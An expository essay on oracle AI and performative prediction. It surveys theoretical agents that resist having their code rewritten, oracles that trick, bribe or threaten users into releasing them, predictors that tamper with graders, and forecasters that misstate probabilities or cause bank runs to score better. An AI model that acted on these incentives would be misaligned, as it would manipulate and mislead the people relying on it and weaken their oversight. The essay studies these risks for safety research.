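The agent may also need to protect itself. In another version, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a program that leaves the box switched off. That program would face the unpredictable world again and make many errors, so the prediction-seeking agent has a reason to prevent the change and behaves much like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. But to guard against threats, it has to observe them, which brings back the errors it was trying to avoid.

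These agents are theoretical, and Ring and Orseau don't require them to be computable. They call their main claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving full proofs only where possible. Still, their case shows that rewarding an agent for good predictions can favour making the world easier to predict. An oracle with no box to program could do this only through its readers, for instance by getting them to reset a gauge.

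### Utility on a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes a remedy for self-delusion. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the state of that model instead of directly from its observations. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs and not about seeing happy dogs, he has a reason to avoid illusions about them.

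His main example has three on/off switches that change together in a fixed pattern. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them breaks the pattern. The agent can observe two of the switches, or override those observations with any values it chooses. It gets a utility of 1 when it correctly guesses the position of the third switch, which it never sees.

If the agent calculates a probability of 0.9 that the third switch is on, it guesses "on" and expects a utility of 0.9. If it starts overriding its observations, it can no longer tell when the pattern has broken, and its probability drifts towards one half. Its expected utility then falls towards 0.5, so it does not override them. Hibbard proves this for the example but does not prove that model-based agents in general avoid deluding themselves. If the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would not need to keep watching.

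Before the agent has learned its model, the designers must also describe what they want it to value, and hope that something in the model matches the description. The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

For oracles, a more serious limitation is that the agent in the example can't affect the hidden switches. Hibbard arranged this to keep the mathematics simple, but it means the example doesn't test whether the agent would steer them. If the agent could jam the third switch on, it would do so and guess "on" forever. In the flood case, Hibbard's remedy would turn an oracle that wants the gauge reading to match its prediction into one that wants the river level to match it. The oracle would leave the gauge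 alone but would still tell the town "no flood".

### AIXI without the utility

A more drastic change is to remove utility altogether, as an online commenter suggested in 2012 in reply to the view that an oracle must have preferences. AIXI weighs possible futures by their probability and utility. Removing the utility term leaves only the probabilities, and the commenter thought this was what people meant by an oracle AI.

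The result depends on how much else they delete. Suppose they keep the step that chooses the best action, and have it pick whichever action leads to the most probable future. In the flood case, an answer that gets the technicians to reset the gauge makes a low reading certain, and no other answer makes any reading certain. The system would therefore give that answer, much as the prediction-seeking agent programs its box.

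To get a pure predictor, they must also remove the choice of action. That leaves the term P(observation | history, action), with somebody else supplying the action. The town could ask how likely a flood is if the operators hear a warning, and how likely it is if they hear nothing. The predictor might give 10 per cent for the first case and 60 per cent for the second. No part of the calculation ranks the two cases, so the predictor doesn't prefer either one, and people decide what to do with the numbers.

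This shows that the mathematics of an ideal agent contains a complete predictor that works without the agent's goals, but not whether anyone can build a comparable system. No computer can run AIXI's predictor exactly, because it considers every program that could be generating its observations. A practical system has to choose which possibilities to examine, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected goals to enter there. The deletion also doesn't show how to train a system so that it ends up like the predictor rather than the agent.

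### An oracle that wants to escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the opposite assumption. Someone has just asked their oracle a question. It can give any of the ordinary outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, or one further output, e. The ordinary outputs end the episode. Output e eventually leads people to release the oracle, perhaps because it contains a trick, a bribe or a threat. The rewards satisfy:

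R(e) > R(oᵢ) for every ordinary output oᵢ

The oracle knows the rewards and maximises them, so it chooses e. The question it was asked makes no difference.

The conclusion follows directly from Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumptions that some output would free the oracle, that the oracle can find it, and that escape earns more than any answer. They offer a little evidence that persuasion might work, mentioning informal experiments in which one person played an oracle and often talked another into letting it out. But those players set out to escape, so their success is not evidence about whether a trained system would want to.

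Armstrong and O'Rourke state in their abstract that most oracles will be motivated to gain control by manipulating their users. Their decision problem can't support that claim, because it assumes the motive. They acknowledge this, writing that they "deliberately assume the worst". Nobody knew how powerful AI would become or how easily an oracle could manipulate people, and they reasoned that a design safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones. They then propose two designs meant to be safe in the hardest case, one that rewards the oracle only for answers nobody reads and one that restricts it to a list of safe answers.

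Engineers use worst cases in the same way when they design a bridge for a load it may never carry. Suppose a design gives an oracle nothing to gain from manipulating its readers, even if the oracle would certainly escape given the chance. The people using that design then don't need to find out how much a real oracle wants to escape. This is a strong form of safety, and someone who doubts that oracles have goals can still value it.

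However, this assurance covers only the dangers that the model includes. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence, but they also assume that it pursues exactly the reward its designers define. Withholding reward for answers that people read removes this oracle's motive to manipulate them. It might not remove that motive from a system whose training had left it with some other goal, since that system could still gain from manipulating its readers when its reward was zero. Their worst case is therefore optimistic about the oracle's goal, and how closely it resembles real oracles depends on the goals that training gives them.

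## What does supervised learning select for?

Training changes a model one update at a time, so to find any goals it might instil, we should look at what each update rewards. The view that training on fixed labels never rewards influence on the world is based on a calculus argument.

### Fit and influence

The calculus comes from research on models whose predictions affect the data. A bank's model may rate a customer as likely to default, for example, and the bank may then charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write θ for the model's adjustable numbers, z for an example together with its label, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on that example. D(θ) is the distribution of examples that turns up once people use the model. The expected loss is then:

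L(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The model's numbers appear twice in this formula. Changing them changes how well the outputs fit a given example, and it also changes which examples turn up. The gradient, the slope that gradient descent follows downhill, therefore has two terms:

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

Here p(z; θ) is the probability of example z when people use the model. The left term measures fit. Following it downhill moves the outputs closer to the labels, with the data held fixed. The right term measures influence. Following it downhill lowers the loss by changing the world, making high-loss examples rarer and low-loss ones more common. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these two routes to a low loss "learning" and "steering".

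The petrol forecaster shows how far apart the two can pull. Let it announce a probability q of a shortage instead of a plain yes or no, and suppose the chance of a shortage is then p(q) = 0.2 + 0.75q. This gives the earlier figures of 20 per cent after a confident "no shortage" and 95 per cent after a confident "shortage". With squared loss, the slope is:

L′(q) = 2(q − p(q)) + 0.75(1 − 2q)

The fit term, 2(q − p(q)), is zero at q = 0.8, where the forecast equals the resulting chance of a shortage. But the influence term is −0.45 there, so gradient descent with both terms raises the forecast until it reaches 1. The true chance of a shortage is then only 0.95, so the forecast is overconfident. Its expected loss is still lower, 0.05 instead of 0.16, because it has made the outcome easier to predict.

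Now suppose the engineers train the forecaster on an archive of past weeks when nobody published a forecast, and shortages occurred in 20 per cent of them. The forecaster's output can't alter the archive, so the 0.75 in the formula, the rate at which the forecast changes the chance of a shortage, becomes 0. The slope is then 2(q − 0.2), and gradient descent settles at 0.2. The same holds for a model with billions of adjustable numbers. If the data do not depend on the model, ∇log p is zero for every example, so the influence term is exactly zero.

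Supervised learning leaves out the influence term even when the data react to the model, because it treats the examples as given and averages ∇ℓ over them. Izzo and colleagues regard this as a defect. In one small example, the loss is zθ and the average value of z is a₁θ + a₀. Following the fit term alone can at best lead to θ = −a₀/a₁, which is twice the optimal value. Their algorithm adds the influence term, but to estimate it they have to deploy a series of models and measure how the data change from one to the next. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) also computes a "performative" part of the gradient on a separate line of its algorithm.

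This work helps the case for non-agentic oracles, although that was not its purpose. Even where influence would pay, an ordinary supervised update doesn't reward it, and researchers who want it rewarded have to write extra code. (Repeated retraining on data that earlier forecasts have affected raises problems of its own.)

### Rewarding what works

Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, do reward influence. The model gives each possible answer a a probability π(a), draws one answer, and waits for a reward R. The update then follows:

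R ∇log π(a)

This has the same form as the influence term, with the reward in place of the loss and the model's own answer in place of the example. It makes an answer more probable in proportion to the reward that followed, regardless of why the reward followed.

Suppose the forecaster announces "shortage" with probability q and "no shortage" otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 if the announcement comes true. Its expected reward is 0.95q + 0.80(1 − q), which increases with q. Training therefore raises q until the forecaster always announces "shortage", even if nobody tells it about panic buying.

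If the engineers run the same method on the archive, "shortage" matches the record 20 per cent of the time and "no shortage" 80 per cent. The slope is now −0.6, and the forecaster learns to say "no shortage". Reinforcement learning therefore rewards influence only when the reward depends on what the answer caused, so it is important to know where any oracle's score comes from.

### Diagrams of the two cases

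Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw this contrast as a pair of charts. A causal influence diagram has arrows from causes to effects. It marks the choice a system makes, the information it has when it chooses, and the quantity it maximises. For systems that answer questions, the arrows that matter here are:

```
Fixed label:     answer → score ← label
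Later outcome:   answer → score ← world state
                 answer → world state
```

When the label is fixed, the answer can't affect it. The same is true in theorem proving, where a program can check a proposed proof, but proposing it doesn't make the theorem true. A share-price forecaster can affect its label if it is scored after people have traded on its forecast. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may go bankrupt and the forecaster would get a perfect score.

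A companion paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019), defines a system as having an incentive to intervene on some part of the world if controlling that part would raise the best expected score the system could achieve. It proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from that part to the score after the links that carry useless information are removed. One of its examples is an app that recommends how much to eat and is scored on the user's fitness. Controlling exercise would help the app because exercise improves fitness. Exercise also dirties gym clothes, but the app would gain nothing by dirtying them because dirty clothes don't make anyone fitter.

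By this test, even a supervised learner has an incentive to intervene on the label, because an arrow leads from the label to the score. It would score better if it could rewrite the archive. But the diagram has no path from its answer to the label, so it can't act on this incentive. Everitt and colleagues compare cases like this to gravity, which people may wish were weaker but can do little about. This conclusion depends on the diagram being right that no such path exists. They warn that designers can overlook one, and mention that the right sequence of moves can make the game Super Mario run arbitrary code.

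In the paper with Kumar, Everitt and colleagues make the stronger claim that a deployed supervised learner keeps acting "as if" its answer does not affect the label, whether or not it does. If the town publishes the archive-trained forecaster's 20 per cent, drivers may react and make a shortage more likely, but the forecaster will keep forecasting 20 per cent. Its parameters are frozen and it no longer receives a score, so its utility is now "a kind of fiction" that helps people predict its behaviour. This account is plausible but not a theorem, because the diagram describes the training set-up and the claim is about the model after deployment.

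### Butlin's argument

Everitt and colleagues treat both systems as agents in different circumstances. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that supervised learning doesn't produce agents. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a bird that learns to eat red pellets is acting, because learning has connected an internal state that tracks red pellets to the pecking. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, would also pass this test, because learning has connected its internal pattern for pandas to the output "panda". Yet AlexNet seems to pursue no goal and performs a function, as a heart does.

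What AlexNet lacks, Butlin argues, is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback simply gives the correct label. He contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level. DQN saw the screen and the score, but nobody told it the right move. It kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after making move a in situation s. After each move, it adjusted that estimate in the direction of:

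R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best move in that situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

For example, a game might give 100 points for opening a door and none for picking up the key. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is half of what the formula gives. The first time the player opens the door, the estimate for opening it rises to 50. The next time the player picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45, so the estimate for picking it up rises to 22.5, even though picking up the key has never earned any points.

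Butlin defines an agent as a system that has learned to produce its outputs selectively. The learning process must be sensitive to how outputs change later inputs, and it must promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode. DQN meets this definition, but AlexNet doesn't.

On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on how it was trained. Suppose engineers recorded DQN's moves and used supervised learning to train another network to copy them. The copy might play just as well, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because it was trained only to match the recorded moves. He also holds that DQN remains an agent after its engineers freeze it. Kenton and colleagues disagree, because by their test the training process is generally an agent but the frozen network is not.

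Butlin's argument gives a good reason to think that supervised learning doesn't create instrumental behaviour of its own accord. But it doesn't rule out a model learning such behaviour from its examples, which is LawZero's worry about language models. If a model faithfully copied a system that manipulated people, it would manipulate them too, however philosophers classified it.

Butlin's distinction also differs slightly from the one based on the gradient. He excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with different payouts and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. He would seem to exclude a forecaster that answers unrelated questions and earns a reward whenever a forecast comes true. But policy gradients would still train that forecaster to cause petrol shortages by forecasting them. For the safety of oracles, whether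 training selected the answer for its effects matters more than whether those effects reach the system's next input.

### Models that read their own words

Language models are a harder test because, when they generate text, each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. A model could therefore make its later predictions easier by steering the text towards something repetitive.

Butlin replies that pre-training gives a model no chance to learn this. Whatever word it predicts, the next input contains the word the human author wrote. Suppose that at some point in a book, authors continue with "However" 60 per cent of the time and "Chapter" 40 per cent, and that the text after "Chapter" is much easier to predict. The usual loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual word. A model that assigns them 60 and 40 per cent has an average loss of 0.67 here, while one that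 assigns 10 and 90, as if to bring about more chapter headings, averages 1.42. This doesn't lower its loss on later text, because the book continues as its author wrote it.

Butlin reaches the same conclusion about systems that look ahead. Some translation systems use beam search, which compares several possible sentences before choosing one. But the output is then the whole sentence, and the system doesn't choose the sentence for its effect on the system's later inputs. Butlin takes the same view of a model that learns to consider later words solely to predict the next one better.

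However, this conclusion applies only to pre-training. Butlin describes how a chatbot built on a pre-trained model could come to act instrumentally. If it can already predict how a user will respond to each possible remark, it needs only a way to evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its remarks accordingly. He calls this kind of prediction a crucial step on one route to agency, but not agency itself.

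### Armstrong drops the utility function

Armstrong and O'Rourke had modelled an oracle as a maximiser of reward, but Armstrong later accepted that an oracle design need not include a reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked whether one of Armstrong's designs needed a utility function or could use a simple sequence predictor instead. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (May 2019), Armstrong answered that the predictor would do.

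The predictor receives a series of observations and has to predict the next one, oₙ. On some occasions a machine erases the prediction, pₙ, before anyone sees it, and the predictor later receives a signal, e, that this has happened. Its task is always to give the best prediction on the assumption of erasure. If no information leaks, then for any two predictions pₙ and p′ₙ:

P(oₙ | history, e, pₙ) = P(oₙ | history, e, p′ₙ)

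In words, the outcome has the same probability whatever the predictor said. This is the condition that makes the influence term zero.

The concession matters because Armstrong had treated oracles and utility maximisers together, and it means that an oracle need not maximise a utility function. But he kept the erasures, noting that without them the only correct predictions are ones that are self-confirming once people have read them. Removing the reward from the design would not have been enough, because the erasures are what keep the outcome independent of the answer.

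### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The strictest version of the case comes from LawZero. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify how to train the predictor inside their Scientist AI. They call it disinterested because training gives it no stake in the effects of its predictions, though it may know a great deal about them. Engineers would train it to answer questions such as how likely a shortage is if the town publishes a warning, but they must not reward, rank or select any version of the predictor because of what its answers lead to.

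Bengio and colleagues also express this requirement as a symmetry. Suppose we swap futures that the predictor's starting assumptions treat as equally likely, and do so throughout the problem. If training is "consequence-invariant", it runs exactly as before, but with the futures swapped. A training rule that rewarded one particular future would fail this test, because the swap would reverse the direction of its rewards.

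In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, provided that it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering the marker. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half when the marker is at position z. If the predictor itself has the left-right symmetry, then:

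b(−z) = −b(z)

To steer the marker towards 5 from any position, a predictor would have to push it right at both 3 and −3, which breaks this rule. Steering towards 0 obeys the rule, because it means pushing left at 3 and right at −3. So the symmetry rules out only some steering, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the symmetry is hard to check from a system's behaviour. They require it of the training process because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

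### What the argument assumes

All these versions need labels that are independent of the answers. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) proposes letting the people who produce the labels see the question, but keeping the oracle's output in a protected system until a simple program compares it with the label. Alex Turner objected in the comments that this program is a physical thing, so an oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Another commenter replied that gradient descent would not optimise for tampering. That is right about the updates, but it doesn't help if a model has already acquired the goal of tampering in some other way.

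The argument also requires that nobody selects models by their later results. A commenter called Ofer described a training rule that seems to depend only on the present task. It replaces all the model's weights with random ones whenever the model fails, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a long run, the surviving models are those that keep succeeding, including any that make their future tasks easy. Gradient descent differs because it moves away from changes that worsen the present score to improve later ones.

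But developers can bring the same kind of selection back by hand. If a company trains ten forecasters on one archive, deploys them all and keeps the one with the best record, it may well keep one that causes shortages, although no update included an influence term. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid engineers to choose between saved versions by their errors after deployment. Engineers may use observations of what happened only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts Scientist AI with today's leading systems, which don't meet this standard because developers reward their outputs for downstream effects.

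Finally, the trained model has to generalise as the training rule suggests. Dai at first wrote that supervised training with a secure grading system eliminates self-confirming predictions, but later doubted this. One model might work out the label and report it. Another might have the goal of making its output match the label by any available means, including changing the label. As long as neither can affect the labels during training, they can give the same answers and have the same loss, so the fit term favours neither. They would behave differently on the first question where the answer could change the outcome.

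## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A forecaster trained on an archive gains nothing by influencing events, because its forecasts cannot alter the archive. In practice, people often publish forecasts and react to them, and engineers then add the outcomes to the data for the next round of training. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) called predictions that affect outcomes in this way "performative". The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something as well as saying something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise.

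### Stable and optimal forecasts

Once a model's forecasts affect its data, "the best model" can mean two things. With θ, D(θ) and ℓ(z; θ) as in the previous section, Perdomo and colleagues define them as follows:

Performatively stable: θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*)

Performatively optimal: θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

To check whether a model is stable, engineers deploy it, collect the resulting data, and test whether any other model would fit those data better. To check whether it is optimal, they compare it with other models, judging each on the data its own deployment would produce.

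In repeated supervised learning, engineers seek a stable model. They fit a model, publish its forecasts, collect the outcomes, and fit a new model to them, repeating this until the model stops changing. Each round treats its data as fixed, so no round rewards the model for influencing outcomes. An agent that cared about its score would instead seek the optimal forecast, the one that scores best on the outcomes it leads to.

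Suppose a newspaper regularly publishes a probability p that a small bank will suffer a run, and that depositors read it. The true probability is then:

0.15 + 0.7p

The engineers start with an archive from before the newspaper published any forecasts, in which 15 per cent of banks suffered runs, so their first model forecasts a 0.15 chance of a run. When the newspaper publishes this, some depositors panic, and runs occur in 25.5 per cent of cases. The engineers retrain the model on those cases, and the newspaper publishes the new forecast of 0.255, which raises the true chance to about 0.33. Each round closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is within 0.01 of it. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate, because 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5, and further retraining leaves it unchanged.

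Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The slope of the loss must rise at a rate of at least γ as the model's numbers change. It must also change no faster than some rate β when either those numbers or the data change. Finally, a change of one unit in the model's numbers must shift the distribution of data by at most ε, where:

ε < γ/β

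For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so a change in the forecast must move the true probability by less than the change itself. In the bank example, the true probability moves by 0.7 times the change in the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped.

A forecaster that counts its influence does something very different. If it announces p, its expected squared error is:

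L(p) = 0.15 + 0.4p(1 − p)

The expected error is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls towards both ends, so the honest forecast that retraining settles on has the worst expected score. If the forecaster announces 1, the true chance of a run becomes 0.85 and the expected error is 0.15. The forecaster has made a run much more likely and has also misreported its chance, since it calls the run certain when there is a 15 per cent chance it won't happen. Announcing 0 would do equally well, with a true chance of 0.15 and the same expected error. But if the formula began with 0.16 instead of 0.15, announcing 1 would be strictly better.

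Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions only weakly influence outcomes. In the bank example, the theorem guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.7, which is little reassurance, and the actual distance is 0.5. The gap is smaller in their own example, a biased coin. With one choice of parameters, the stable forecast of heads is 0.75 and is accurate, while the optimal forecast is 0.83 and makes the true chance 0.77. The optimal forecast slightly overstates the chance of heads because doing so makes the coin a little more predictable.

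A retrained forecaster responds to changes in how people react. If depositors became calmer, so that the true chance was 0.15 + 0.5p, where p is the announced forecast, retraining would lower the forecast from 0.5 to 0.3. But this would happen only after the outcomes had changed, and the system would never prefer 0.3 because of the effects of announcing it.

Like the work of Izzo and colleagues, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) argues that training should account for how predictions influence outcomes, because stable solutions can be far from optimal. A business choosing which loans to offer may want this. But it would train an oracle to influence what it predicts, which someone building one hopes to avoid.

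### When influence is strong

If people react so strongly to a forecast that raising it by one point raises the outcome by more than one, plain retraining can produce predictions that never settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a website that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. Suppose visitors would watch a video for 1 minute based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives predictions of 1, 2.5, 4.75 and then 8.1 minutes, and they keep growing.

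Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. With a penalty of suitable size, the prediction in this example settles at 2 minutes. The video then gets 4 minutes of viewing, so the prediction is stable but only half the true value. The ranking is still correct, because a video of twice the quality would settle at twice the prediction. Retraining can therefore rank videos by quality even when the website's own influence is larger than the effect of quality, but the predicted times may not be accurate.

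Hardt also shows how to measure a forecast's influence on the outcome. In the bank example, the first three forecasts are 0.15, 0.255 and 0.3285. The strength of the feedback is the second change divided by the first, 0.0735/0.105 = 0.7. Engineers could use this to calculate the stable forecast, 0.15/(1 − 0.7) = 0.5, without further retraining. The method fails if depositors' habits also change between rounds for other reasons.

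### Two forecasts that both come true

The bank example has only one self-confirming forecast. Suppose instead that depositors ignore any forecast below 0.5 and panic at any forecast of 0.5 or above. The true chance of a run is 0.40 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. Now two forecasts come true if the newspaper announces them:

| Forecast | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
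| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A forecaster that accounts for its own influence announces 0.98, because that forecast has the lower error. The forecaster is honest, but it has caused runs at almost every bank. Retraining leads to either 0.40 or 0.98, whichever is on the same side of 0.5 as the starting point. If the archive comes from quiet years, the result is 0.40. If it comes from a financial crisis in which 60 per cent of banks suffered runs, the first forecast is 0.60, depositors panic, and the next forecast is 0.98. The system reaches this harmful forecast without aiming for it, and further retraining keeps it there.

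Small samples make this worse. Suppose the forecast is 0.40 and the engineers retrain on only the latest ten cases each time. The chance that at least five of the ten banks suffer runs is 37 per cent, and that would push the next forecast to 0.5 or above and set off the panic. The forecast would fall back below 0.5 only after a sample with no more than four runs, which happens about once in 80 million samples when the true chance of a run is 0.98. With a hundred cases per round, the chance of the first jump falls to about 3 per cent, but the jump still becomes likely over enough rounds. The system therefore tends to end up at the forecast an agent would have chosen, because when the outcome is very predictable, few samples differ enough from the forecast to move it away.

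Some situations have no self-confirming forecast. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the event never happens if the forecast is at least 0.5 and always happens if it is lower. A regulator who rescues a bank whenever the newspaper predicts a run could create this pattern. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence announces exactly 0.5, which is never accurate but limits the expected squared error to 0.25.

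### Predict-O-Matic

The researcher Abram Demski turned the disagreement about such systems into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A company has built a machine that learns to predict almost anything, and the staff argue about what it will do once people act on its predictions. An intern worries that several predictions could each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs towards what they should have been, without planning for a high score, and that it might cycle through predictions instead of finding a self-fulfilling one.

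An economist then compares the machine's workings to a prediction market. If many small predictors compete inside it, one of them could gain by causing events that the others fail to foresee, much as a trader might bet that a company will collapse and then sabotage the company. Demski didn't endorse any character's account, and meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them had got it right.

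The bank examples partly support both the intern and the mathematician. A learner that takes its data as given does not choose between self-confirming forecasts, but it can still end up with a bad one, depending on where it starts and on chance. The economist's worry depends on whether the training method credits parts of the machine for outcomes they caused, and many methods do not.

A learner might also make self-fulfilling prophecies without modelling its own workings in any detail. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post responding to this debate, suggests that a rough belief that extremely good predictors exist could be enough.

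### Why proper scoring rules fail

Someone might hope to solve the problem by scoring forecasts better. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which an honest forecast has the best expected score. If S(p, q) is the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q, the rule is proper if, for every p and q:

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

Negative squared error meets this condition, and so does the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which developers use to pre-train language models. But the condition compares forecasts while holding q fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and that a 1956 paper by McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly.

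Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If announcing p makes the true probability f(p), a score-maximising forecaster picks the p with the highest expected score, S(p, f(p)). It can raise this score by being more honest, but also by making the outcome more certain, because an honest forecast of 0.95 has a lower expected error than an honest forecast of 0.5.

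The petrol forecaster from earlier sections shows why the second way usually matters more. Its honest forecast of a shortage was 0.80. If it announces 0.81 instead, the true chance rises to 0.8075. The forecast is now off by 0.0025, which adds about 0.000006 to the expected squared error. But the outcome has become easier to predict, which lowers that error by about 0.0046, hundreds of times more than the misstatement adds.

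A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best forecast when the event's probability, q, is fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there is a situation with exactly one honest forecast in which some dishonest forecast scores better. They also show that if f, the function that gives q for each forecast, is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it lies at the edge of the range. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the world.

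In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run examples, the honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If readers respond as their formula describes and the newspaper scores by squared error, the best forecast is 1, which isn't honest because it makes the true chance about 0.95. Retraining would instead move the forecast to 0.1 if it started below 0.6, or to 0.9 if it started above 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors could be when a forecast has a linear influence on the outcome. With two possible outcomes, if changing the forecast shifts the true probability by a fifth as much, the forecaster may misstate that probability by up to 10 percentage points. They then simulated 1,000 random situations with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the simulations finished within the time limit. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities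 averaged 0.100, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. These situations are artificial, and the simulations assume that the forecaster knows exactly how people will respond. They show how much an ideal agent could gain by misreporting, but not whether real training would produce such an agent.

For questions with two possible answers, a scoring rule can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Such a rule penalises some errors vastly more than others, which would make it hard to use in training. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee near-honest forecasts in general. Training avoids the problem if it holds fixed f(p), the outcome probabilities that result from forecast p, while it improves p, as repeated supervised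 learning does. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such a system would settle on honest forecasts without optimising which one it reaches. This is a reason to change how the forecaster learns, as well as how people score it.

### Forecasters built on language models

These results are becoming relevant in practice because developers now train language models to forecast real events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that learned from rewards for correct forecasts and could profit in real-money prediction markets. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence and reports probabilities on several dates before an event. Once the outcome is known, a proper score rewards all of those forecasts.

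Both methods use reinforcement learning, so they would reward a model for influencing events if people acted on its forecasts before those events. A model that caused a bank run by predicting one would be rewarded for a correct prediction.

No published experiment seems to have let a forecaster of this kind influence the outcomes it was scored on. *AlphaBet* shows that a model can learn to report distorted probabilities even without such influence, because of a common step in GRPO, a training method that rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same question. An experiment on influence would have to distinguish such errors from exaggeration that looks deliberate.

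Language models can also affect their own training data without making forecasts. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the same loop in "self-evolving" systems, which learn from data that their earlier versions helped produce. Hardt's analysis covers models trained on a mix of human text and text from earlier models, and gives conditions under which the first model's influence fades. These results describe where such loops settle, and don't involve a model that prefers one outcome to another.

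### Training methods that reward influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence on what it predicts, even if training sends no gradient through that influence. The model might search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers, or competition between companies, might select models by their results. A model trained only on history might start to exploit its influence after deployment, once it has evidence of that influence. Developers might also build powerful models by a method that does not use gradients.

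The best experimental evidence concerns selection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish incentives that exist from incentives that a learner responds to. They call an incentive hidden when a learner could improve its score by changing its future data but never learns to do so. They designed two very small tests in which a learner that responded to the incentive would be easy to spot.

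In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting 0.6, for example, adds 0.36 to the present expected error but removes the next step's uncertainty about the first number. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never increased their present error to make the next step more predictable.

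Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it compares their latest losses, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations, learners often began to predict more than 0.5, giving up accuracy now for an easier task later. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found this more often with larger populations and more frequent selection.

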